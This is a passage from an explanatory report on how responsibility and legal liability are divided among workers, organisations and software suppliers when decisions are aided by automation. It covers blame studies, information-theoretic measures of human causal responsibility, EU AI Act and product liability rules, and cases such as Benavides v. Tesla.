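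| Choi and colleagues | The hospital only | From no doctor at all to one with an independent judgement | The hospital's responsibility rises, unless the doctor is closely involved |
| Carro and Lagnado | The user, the AI and, in one study, the developer | Whether the user chose the harmful means | Blame follows that choice; the developer's presence relieves the user |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The victim, the user, the company and, at first, the AI | A line on each party's capacity to prevent the harm | Some of the AI's share reaches the user or the victim |

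The second column explains much of the disagreement. Choi and colleagues could not have found blame moving down to the doctor, and Nyilasy and colleagues could not have found it moving up to the bank. Both results could be true of the same event. A lender that brought in an AI might be blamed more than before, while its loan officers also looked worse next to the machine than they would have next to a colleague, because the total amount of blame need not stay the same. A slider that runs from the AI to the worker fixes that total, so any blame taken off the AI goes to the worker.

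The list of candidates does not explain everything, since the mental health patients could have chosen the company and did not. In that survey, as in the car studies, people learned that the human had decided or was supposed to intervene. In the lending vignettes they had to guess, and many seem to have assumed that the human could overrule the AI. That assumption is natural and true of many jobs, but the German loan consultants could not overrule theirs. Nyilasy and colleagues suspect that their effect might reverse if the story described the human as constrained by procedure, but none of these studies tested that.

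Whether people are judging themselves or someone else makes a smaller difference. In the fourth lending study, people rated themselves 8 to 10 points less responsible than a stranger in the same job, whether or not the teammate was an AI. A worker's colleagues and customers will probably hold him more responsible than he holds himself, even if they all read the same account.

Even for cars, it is not settled whether people blame the human or the system more. Carro and Lagnado cite two other studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system, and conclude that the findings depend on context. Nearly all of the evidence comes from strangers who read a paragraph online, with no victim in front of them and nothing at stake, whereas a real customer has a grievance.

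### Which way blame moves

A machine seems most likely to shift blame onto the person beside it when both have failed and the person's job was to catch the error. Blame also shifts that way when people see the machine as a tool that only does what it is told, or when they are choosing whether to blame the machine or the person. It tends to move upstream, to the organisation or developer, when the machine acted alone, when somebody tells the public that the human had only a token part, or when people can see that either might be at fault.

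An applicant who is refused a loan usually has to choose between blaming the officer in front of her and blaming "the system". If the refusal letter stated that a model had set the result and that nobody at the branch could change it, her situation would be closer to that of the people who read about the AI acting alone in the hospital, and she would probably blame the bank more. The bank therefore has a reason to leave that statement out and keep the officer's signature.

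## How can a worker's real contribution to an outcome be measured?

To judge whether the readers of those vignettes blamed the worker too much, we need an independent measure of the worker's contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, leaving aside whether the person deserves blame. It depends on how well someone who had seen only the machine's output could predict the final outcome. If the prediction would always be right, the human added nothing.

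### Entropy and the formula

To put a number on this, they use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A certain event has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. If a bank approves 90% of applications, its decisions have 0.469 bits, because a guess of "approved" is usually right. The formula multiplies the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

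H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. In the simplest case, a machine gives a recommendation Y and a person then makes the decision X. The person's causal responsibility is the share of the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about X and Y together. The general formula has the same form but replaces Y with everything the automation measured, inferred and selected.

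Suppose software recommends approving half of a loan officer's applicants and refusing the other half. If he always follows it, H(X|Y) and his causal responsibility are both 0. Now suppose he overrides a random 10% of the recommendations, approvals and refusals alike.

1. He still approves half of all applicants, because the overrides in the two directions cancel out. H(X) is therefore 1 bit.
2. After a recommendation to approve, he approves with a probability of 0.9 and refuses with a probability of 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. It is the same after a recommendation to refuse.
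3. His causal responsibility is 0.469/1, or about 47%.

The formula gives the same 47% whether he chose the overrides by rolling a ten-sided die or by spotting the software's mistakes. The table compares five officers, assuming the software is wrong about 10% of applicants, equally often in each direction.

| What the officer does | Causal responsibility | Decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
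| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 10% |
| Overrides a random 10% | 0.47 | 18% |
| Overrides exactly the 10% that are wrong | 0.47 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Does the opposite of every recommendation | 0 | 90% |

The formula counts any independent variation, good or bad. An officer who reverses everything scores zero because his decisions are perfectly predictable, although applicants would be far better off without him. Douer and Meyer avoid these cases in their theoretical work by assuming a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the machine is and so departs from it only for good reason. The problem returns when researchers apply the formula to real people's decisions.

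A score of zero is also ambiguous, because an officer may get it when the software blocks overrides, when he is too lazy to read the files, or when he reads every file and happens to agree with the software each time. In the last case he could have done the job alone, but the formula gives him credit only for what the software could not have supplied. The formula also does not divide the rest of the responsibility among the developer, the vendor and the bank, whose choices all reach the officer as one recommendation.

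Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapon systems in which software classifies an object as a target and a human decides whether to attack it. The human's share depends largely on how well the human and the software can each tell targets from other objects. If both weigh the possible mistakes alike, the human's share falls below 20% once the software is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero above three times, even though the human always makes the final decision. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, and expect that some people will be kept there only to satisfy regulators.

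The human's share rises again if the human and the software weigh mistakes differently. When the software is three times as sensitive as the human, that share goes from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, because a sensible person relies less on software set to different priorities. A loan officer who worries about rejecting creditworthy newcomers would have reason to overrule a model built to avoid defaults, if the bank let him.

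### Calculated, actual and perceived responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors. In each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether it was defective or intact. Defective items were generally longer, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be certain. A red or green square showed how a computer had classified the item.

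Half of the students had an easy version of the task, in which a good inspector working alone would get about 87% right, and half had a hard version, in which she would get about 69% right. Every student worked with two computer aids, one about 87% accurate and the other about 69% accurate.

| Student's task | Computer aid | Calculated best share for the student | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
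| Hard | 69% accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | 87% accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | 69% accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | 87% accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students on the hard task should have left nearly everything to the accurate aid. They took on almost four times the calculated share and did worse than if they had simply copied the aid. Much of their 46% was therefore unhelpful variation, like the officer's die rolls, so the figure is not a sign of meaningful human control.

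A second experiment gave 30 other students the hard task and two accurate aids. One was designed for very different priorities and flagged 65% of the intact items in order to miss almost no defects. In the model, the student's best share is 73% with that aid and 12% with the other. Douer and Meyer report that across the experiments the model's calculations correlated strongly with what students did and with how much they thought they had contributed. The only bias they found was that weak inspectors took too large a share when they had a strong aid.

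The students' ratings of their own contribution followed the same pattern as their actual contributions, but depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had done. This may matter outside the laboratory, since a vendor's brochure can change what a worker thinks of a system without changing what the worker does.

The students rated another person in the same position much as they rated themselves. This comparison is weak, because the questions about themselves were about how far they had relied on the aid, while the question about the other person was whether a human "remains responsible for the classification process". A student could agree with that just because classifying items is the human's job. Douer and Meyer also rescaled both sets of answers before comparing them, which would probably have hidden a general tendency to rate other people higher.

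These students had also just done the task themselves, so none of them was an outsider in the way a manager is. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) instead used pairs in which one participant, the "actor", worked with the system, because actors may perceive responsibility differently from observers. A dairy in Israel is a small workplace example of that difference.

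### The dairy operator

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studies a cheese factory with 30 milk tanks. When a sensor reports that a tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor report that a tank is empty when it contains milk, and an operator who trusts the sensor ruins the milk. The operator could instead walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes 15 minutes.

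Each tank runs empty about 4.8 times a day, so only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that their memory of whether a tank was empty was right about 90% of the time. Suppose an alert arrives and the operator thinks the tank still has milk.

1. He is almost certainly wrong. In 4,000 alerts he would have this suspicion about 400 times when the tank was empty, and about once when it was not. The chance that the alert is false is therefore only about 0.2%.
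2. Flushing a tank that has milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average. Multiplied by the exact probability (0.00225), that is an expected cost of about 11 shekels.
3. Checking a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in delayed production, an expected cost of about 748 shekels.

On these figures, checking would be worthwhile only if the operator's memory were right at least about 99.8% of the time. The best operator therefore presses the button at every alert, so his causal responsibility is zero.

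Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five members of staff and asked how responsible the operator was for the loss.

| Who was judging | Trusted a false alert half an hour after a refill (10,000 shekels lost) | Trusted a false alert some hours after a refill (2,000 lost) | Doubted a true alert and checked (750 lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A control-room operator | Low | Low | Low |
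| Shift supervisor | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Chief financial officer | Full | Partial | Responsible |
| Quality assurance manager | Full | Partial | Low |
| Production line worker | Full | Full | Responsible |

Most of the five respondents thought the operator who went to check had acted properly, although he was the only one of the three operators who departed from the cheapest policy. Four of the five held the operator in the most expensive loss fully responsible, even though he had followed that policy. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to support a stronger conclusion. The operator among the five had an interest in excusing a colleague, and the others may have meant that the tanks were the operator's job.

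The shift supervisor also had a better argument than the zero suggests. In the first incident he had filled the tank himself half an hour earlier, and a tank lasts about four hours, so he would have known the alert was false. He said the operator could have called him. But 30 tanks produce about 144 alerts a day, and trusting one without checking costs an expected 1.3 shekels, so calling each time would hardly be worth it. A screen showing when each tank was last filled would have given the operator the same information at little cost, but the factory's managers would have had to provide it.

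### Measures for a single event

The dairy calculation describes the average alert, but an inquiry usually has to judge one decision. Entropy cannot be used for this, because a single event does not reveal the probabilities the formula needs. Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore propose two other measures in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to an unauthorised trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned, and they ask whether people who ignore such a warning should always have to resign.

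One measure gives the share that the person contributed to the information behind the decision. It compares estimates of the situation based on the machine alone, the person's own observations alone, and both together. The other measure rates how reasonable the person's action was, given everything she knew at the time. An action with the highest expected value scores 1, and worse actions score less.

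Douer and Meyer's abstract worked example fits a bank clerk who checks transactions for fraud. Suppose a fifth of the transactions she sees are fraudulent, and the software flags one of them.

1. Judging by the flag alone, the probability of fraud is 72%.
2. Her own observation points strongly the other way. Judging by that alone, the probability is 1%.
3. Combining the two correctly gives 8%.
4. On a standard scale of distance between probability estimates (the Jensen–Shannon distance), the combined estimate is 0.58 from the software's and 0.16 from hers. Her share is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.16), or 79% before rounding.
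5. Letting the transaction through has an expected value of 7.6 points and blocking it −8.4, so letting it through scores 1 for reasonableness.

The transaction turns out to be fraudulent, as will happen in 8% of such cases, and the bank loses 20 points. The clerk contributed most of the information behind this outcome, but she deserves no blame for it. The dairy staff had no such way to separate bad luck from bad judgement.

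The reasonableness score has a technical flaw, because the score of an inferior action depends on the unit used to measure value. The formula raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the difference in expected value. An operator who checks a suspicious milk tank gives up about 737 shekels in expected value, so his score is practically zero when calculated in shekels and 0.48 when calculated in thousands of shekels. Anyone using the score in a disciplinary hearing would first have to justify the unit.

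A more serious problem is that the worked example assumes the person knows the machine's error rates. The loan officer has never seen the test report and does not know them, so a score calculated from the report would measure the contribution of a better-informed officer.

A worker's abilities also change during a shift. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) models decisions that unfold over time and finds that a person's causal responsibility is sensitive to changes in their ability to detect problems, for example through fatigue, an effect it calls a "Responsibility Cliff". A figure calculated for a rested operator may therefore be badly wrong for the same person at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

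### Three factories in a row

Game theorists assess responsibility by asking who could have prevented the harm, without using averages. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, imagine three factories that each have to dump a load of waste into a lake. Factory 1 can use lake A or B, factory 2 can use B or C, and factory 3 can use A or C. If two loads go into the same lake, its fish die. The factories act in order, and each sees what the earlier ones did.

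Under Mohsen and Naumov's main definition, a factory is responsible for dead fish if it had, at some point, a strategy that would have saved the fish in all three lakes whatever the others did.

| Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Factory 3 | Fish | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | All live | |
| A | B | A | Some die | Factory 3 |
| A | C | A or C | Some die | Nobody |
| B | C | A | All live | |
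| B | C | C | Some die | Factory 3 |
| B | B | A or C | Some die | Nobody |

Under this definition, only factory 3 is ever responsible, because no later factory can undo its good choice. Factory 2 never has a strategy that is sure to save the fish, because factory 3 can still kill them. Yet when factory 1 uses lake A and factory 2 then uses lake C, factory 2 has made it certain that fish will die, but the definition does not hold it responsible. Mohsen and Naumov discuss another definition that would include factory 2, because it holds responsible whoever removes the last chance of a good outcome. The measure that Bartling and Fischbacher used to explain punishments would also single out factory 2 if people expected the factories to choose at random.

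Factory 3 is responsible only where it knows what the others have done and still has a harmless lake to use, so this result doesn't prove that frontline workers are responsible just because they act last. Mohsen and Naumov also consider factories that choose without knowing one another's choices. None of those factories has a strategy that guarantees the fish will live, so nobody is ever responsible. An officer who can't tell which scores are wrong is more like those factories than factory 3.

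Responsibility depends just as much on having a harmless lake to choose. In the rows where nobody is responsible, factory 3 can still choose between two lakes, but both choices kill fish. The California intermediary who could pick only between two unfair splits was in the same position, as is an officer whose software sends the refusal whatever he enters. These features of the diagram represent the control and knowledge conditions discussed earlier.

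The answer also depends on who counts as a single party. If one company owns factories 2 and 3, it can save the fish whatever factory 1 does, so it is responsible every time they die. A company that owns factories 1 and 2 can't guarantee that the fish survive. A bank that sets the threshold and employs the officer controls two moves in a row, like the company that owns factories 2 and 3, so treating the officer as a separate player hides the bank's power over the result.

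Mohsen and Naumov's definition ignores the effort needed to prevent harm, which leads to a strange result in the dairy. It makes the operator responsible for the ruined milk because he could always have saved it by climbing the ladder at every alert, although his causal responsibility on Douer and Meyer's measure is zero. Climbing at every alert was impossible, because 144 checks of 15 minutes each would take 36 hours a day. He could respond to any one alert but not all of them, just as a code reviewer can read any one change properly but not all 200. An investigator who looks at a single failure will easily miss this.

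A bank could calculate its officers' average causal responsibility from its own files, because the formula uses only the recommendation and the final decision in each case. A figure near zero would mean that the officers change almost none of the outcomes, but it wouldn't show whether the officers or the override rules are the reason. To judge whether an officer acted reasonably in signing a particular refusal, the bank's managers would also need the model's error rates for similar applicants.

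## How does the law divide information duties and liability along the chain?

The bank's managers need the model's error rates to judge the loan officer fairly, but the supplier can usually refuse to share them unless the contract requires it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require suppliers of credit-scoring systems to disclose something close to these figures, but not before December 2027. Other laws determine who has to prove what after a failure, and who pays.

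Suppose the refused applicant borrows from another lender and pays €3,000 more in interest. Banks generally have no legal duty to lend, so a mistaken refusal is not in itself a legal wrong. She can recover the €3,000 only if a more specific rule gives her a claim.

### Requiring a human overseer

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The company that puts such a system on the market under its own name is the "provider", and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer". In the loan example, the vendor is the provider if it sells the model under its own name, and the bank is the deployer. Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 contain the main duties, and the European Commission publishes their current text.

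| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that give the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it | The vendor warns the bank about short credit histories |
| 14 | Provider | A system whose overseers can understand its limits, notice their own over-reliance, override its output and stop it | The software lets an overseer set a score aside |
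| 25 | Original provider or supplier | Help for whoever has become the provider, including "known limitations and failure modes" | The developer passes its test findings to the vendor |
| 26 | Deployer | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support; notice to the people affected | The bank gives somebody real power over refusals and tells the applicant that it uses the system |

These rules mainly address information. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", so neither a warning deep in a test report nor a brochure containing the word "validated" would be enough. A July 2026 regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added the phrase about failure modes and made breaches of Article 25's information duties punishable by fines. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a bank must also assess a credit-scoring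 system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it for the first time.

The rules do less to increase the loan officer's control. Overseers must be able to override the system, but the bank chooses them, and Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff. It could appoint three people at head office and leave the officer with only a form to sign. He would then have no more power than before, and perhaps no more information, because the instructions go to the bank. The July amendments require employers to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of it.

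The Act also obliges providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that this focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a bank that pays officers by the number of files they close encourages the bias, and a notice from the provider will not change that incentive.

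The duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm COBALT. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that installed the invented model in 2026 and didn't change it could keep using it without following these rules. The rules would apply if the bank had the fault repaired and the repair counted as a significant change, which could discourage it from making the repair.

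The Act punishes breaches with fines, which go to the state, and gives the applicant no right to compensation. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive may help her sooner. From 20 November 2026, a consumer whose credit assessment involved automated processing can ask the lender for an explanation and for a person to review the decision. She would not get her €3,000, but the reviewer might consider her foreign repayment records and approve the loan.

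### Critics of the human in the loop

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies then do harm by making officials and the public comfortable with systems they ought to question, and by letting agency leaders and vendors shift responsibility to frontline staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

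In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make the related criticism that lawmakers tend to assume a person and a machine together will combine the strengths of both, when they may combine the weaknesses. The paper distinguishes nine roles that a human can play, including correcting errors, treating the affected person with dignity, slowing the process down and being somebody to hold accountable. It urges lawmakers to decide which of these they want. A loan officer who breaks bad news kindly treats the applicant with dignity, but that isn't evidence that the bank corrects errors.

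*Humans, Machines, and Decision Responsibility*, ADM+S's summary of an Australian research project, makes the same complaint about people who act as a "rubber stamp". *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) likewise calls a human who can only approve "evidence of process, not accountability".

Defenders of the AI Act can fairly answer part of this criticism. Besides requiring human oversight, the Act regulates training data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 aims oversight particularly at the risks that remain after those measures. The Act also requires the overseer to have authority, which someone who only rubber-stamps decisions lacks. Removing the overseer would not obviously help the applicant, because the model has no field for the evidence in her favour. Researchers at HIIG in Berlin found that staff at some lenders do intervene.

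The worry about legitimacy remains despite this reply, because a bank could meet the requirement only on paper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A bank whose overseers never override the system could pass a checklist. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for six months or more, and a regulator with little money could at least use these to find banks whose overseers almost never depart from the system, and ask them why.

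### Moving the burden of proof

People harmed by software often have to prove facts that appear only in the manufacturer's files. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, changes this for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable even if nobody was careless.

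In the paper on liability sinks, a hypothetical patient's clinician accepts a program's advice to start insulin. Suppose the advice is wrong and injures the patient.

1. He sues the manufacturer, with enough evidence to make his claim plausible.
2. He asks the court to order disclosure of the relevant evidence, such as test results. The court has to keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets.
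3. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the program was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the program obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
4. If the evidence is still too technical for him to prove his case without excessive difficulty, he need only show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely.
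5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.
6. If it fails, the clinician's own mistake does not reduce what it owes the patient, and no contract can exclude its liability to him.

An English court, by contrast, starts by presuming that a computer was working. The directive would have suited the subpostmasters' situation better, although it would not have covered their losses.

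The patient can still sue the clinician or her hospital for negligence, and the manufacturer can seek a contribution under national law. Lawton and colleagues expected the clinician to become the target because the company was too hard to sue, but the patient no longer has to choose her for that reason.

The directive also reduces the practical importance of responsibility gaps, because a manufacturer can owe compensation for a harm for which nobody deserves blame. However, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was in its control, could not have revealed the defect. This defence might apply to Matthias's unpredictable learning machines. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, reports that Finland will continue to deny it to manufacturers.

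The directive does not compensate the refused applicant. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. According to its preamble, purely economic loss and discrimination do not by themselves lead to liability. The developer would therefore not owe her the €3,000, even though it knew about the fault and could not have used the defence.

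A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made ordinary fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy has passed its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026, which gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*). An Italian applicant would find it easier to prove why the bank refused her, though she would probably still need to show that the refusal was unlawful.

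### How far the new product rules have reached

An EU directive binds private companies only once a country turns it into national law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reported that by August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other states had drafts, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no visible progress.

Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that the German parliament went further than the government's draft by letting courts order third parties, including suppliers, to disclose evidence. This would matter in a chain like the invented one, where the developer holds the test report and the claimant may not have sued the developer. Such an order is weaker against a third party than against a defendant, because the third party can withhold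 trade secrets and the court does not presume a defect if the third party discloses nothing.

The Swedish parliament's announcement *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) proposes a start date of 1 January 2027, so Sweden will miss the deadline. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland's government promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December.

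The national laws also differ in content, although the directive is supposed to make them uniform. The blog Inside Privacy describes a Danish draft under which distributors, a category that might include the vendor, are liable unless they show they were not at fault. Finland's draft rules out fines for ignoring an order on how to present evidence.

In Britain the old law still applies. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, proposing to treat software and AI as products. The Commission expects to deliver its final report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate. For now, an English patient mostly has to prove negligence.

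In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that judges could already achieve some of the directive's effects. If a hospital or company fails to keep or disclose information it controls, the court can infer that the information would have hurt that party's case. She also wants designers and the institutions that approve a tool to bear more of the burden of justifying it. Doctors would remain legally accountable for the final decision but would not be negligent simply for disagreeing with a program that is more accurate on average.

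Under existing law, as she describes it, a doctor who follows official clinical guidelines ordinarily has strong evidence of having acted reasonably, and one who departs from them has to explain why. If guidelines begin to recommend particular AI tools, those doctors may face the same pressure as the recruiting director who said that only choosing something else needed defending.

### Protecting the person in the driving seat

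The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, goes furthest in protecting the person using the automated system. It allows the government to authorise cars that can drive themselves safely and legally. While such a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence because of how it drives. The company responsible for the car's self-driving ability is accountable to the regulator for how the car drives.

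The Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or to give false information, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Fujitsu and Boeing knew of faults that the people relying on their systems did not, and a rule like this targets that kind of silence. Companies also commit an offence if they market a driver-assistance feature in a way that could make people think the car drives itself.

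Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim of an accident the car causes, so the victim does not have to work out who in the chain was responsible. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else at fault.

The user loses her immunity once the car signals her to take over and the time allowed for this runs out. She is then liable for its driving like any other driver. A sleepy passenger might then have to take over a car in difficulty, much as the Air France pilots had to take over the plane. Whether the law protects her will depend on how much warning authorised cars must give. She also remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition.

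The immunity would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe or Kevin Aziz Riad in Los Angeles either, even if the crashes had happened in Britain under the Act. Neither car was authorised to drive itself, and the law expects someone using a driver-assistance system to keep watching the road. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the immunity depends on an authorisation scheme that ministers still had to set up. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

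No country appears to have a similar law for lending. Under one, a regulator would have to authorise the credit model to make decisions by itself. The officer could not be punished for delivering the result, the vendor would commit an offence by hiding the defect, and an insurer would pay the applicant before anyone had settled who was at fault. Banks might well oppose it, because they would lose the officer's signature as a defence.

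### Letting a jury divide the fault

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, for taking his eyes off the road and keeping his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

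The jury set the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed 33% of this, or about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total, although the jury assigned the driver twice as much fault.

Tesla said that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

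One verdict can't show how juries generally treat carmakers, and two Californian juries had found for Tesla in 2023. The 67% is compatible with the prediction by Awad and colleagues that jurors will go easier on the machine when both drivers fail. But participants in their studies couldn't award punitive damages, which jurors may award to change how the company behaves even if they think the driver made the worse mistake.

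If a jury could divide the €3,000, it might put 50% of the fault on the bank, 30% on the developer, 15% on the vendor and 5% on the officer. Under a rule like Florida's, the applicant would have to collect €900 from the developer and would lose that money if the developer were bankrupt. The EU directive avoids this problem for the losses it covers, because a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which then divide the cost among themselves. The officer's €150 would normally fall on the bank, since employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work.

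A jury needs evidence to arrive at sensible percentages. It could not put 30% on the developer unless somebody had found the test report.

### Shifting liability by contract

Companies can also use contracts to divide the cost in advance. A vendor may cap its liability at a year's fees and require the bank to check the model's results. The bank may demand an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it for claims by customers. If the bank had to pay the applicant, whether it could get the money back would probably depend on the contract. A large bank can often negotiate an indemnity, but a small lender may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

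These agreements bind only the companies that sign them, so they do not stop an outsider from suing. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by the company Workday, and every employer rejected him. Workday argues that its software evaluates candidates and the employer chooses. Montgomery reports that a federal judge in San Francisco let Mobley's discrimination case proceed on 22 June 2026, and that the judge had earlier allowed a claim that a vendor can share liability when an employer hands part of its hiring to the vendor's tools. Nobody has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. Courts can also reject attempts to blame the software itself. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for the false statements it made about fares.

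Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but it can use one to give up its right to recover money from a small company whose defective software it built into its product. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information and help the supplier will give. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that supply chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines.

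The AI Act does allow one disclaimer that frees a model's provider from sharing information. If a bank builds its own credit tool from a general-purpose model, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the model's original provider would normally have to supply documentation and known failure modes. The original provider owes the bank neither if it clearly specified that its model must not become a high-risk system. The bank would then have the duties of a provider without the information it needs to fulfil them. A careful bank would choose another model, but a bank that didn't read the terms might miss the disclaimer.

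An employer can in principle recover its losses from the worker who caused them. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver had injured his father, a co-worker, by reversing carelessly. The employer's insurer paid the father and then sued the driver in the employer's name, and Britain's highest court held that the driver had to repay the money. The decision was unpopular, and insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except for collusion or wilful misconduct. German courts limit what an employee owes according to how careless he was. He owes nothing for slight negligence, usually shares the loss for ordinary negligence, and may have to bear all of it for gross negligence.

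Under the German rule, the loan officer who could not have known about the fault would owe his bank nothing. He could still lose his bonus or his job, since neither requires an indemnity clause.

### Claims that might pay the applicant

The applicant's best claims come from older laws not written with AI in mind. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, and it restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An officer's signature may therefore not protect the bank if the score nearly always determines the decision. To win compensation from the bank, the applicant would have to show that it broke the rules and that the breach caused her to pay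 extra interest.

If she were a foreign national living in Britain, she could also turn to discrimination law. A model that underrates people with short British credit histories is likely to put foreign nationals at a disadvantage, and the Equality Act 2010 prohibits this unless the bank can show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Limiting defaults is a legitimate aim, but the bank would have trouble showing that the model is proportionate if it could have counted foreign repayment records at little cost.

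The bank would be liable for what its officer did at work, even if it had not approved his actions. The Equality Act can also make the officer personally liable, unless he reasonably relied on his employer's statement that the refusal was lawful. An officer with doubts about the model could ask the bank for that statement in writing. The statement would protect him less if he had already seen creditworthy newcomers fail the model's assessment for a year, because a court might then find his reliance on it unreasonable.

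## Should control move down the chain, or responsibility move up?

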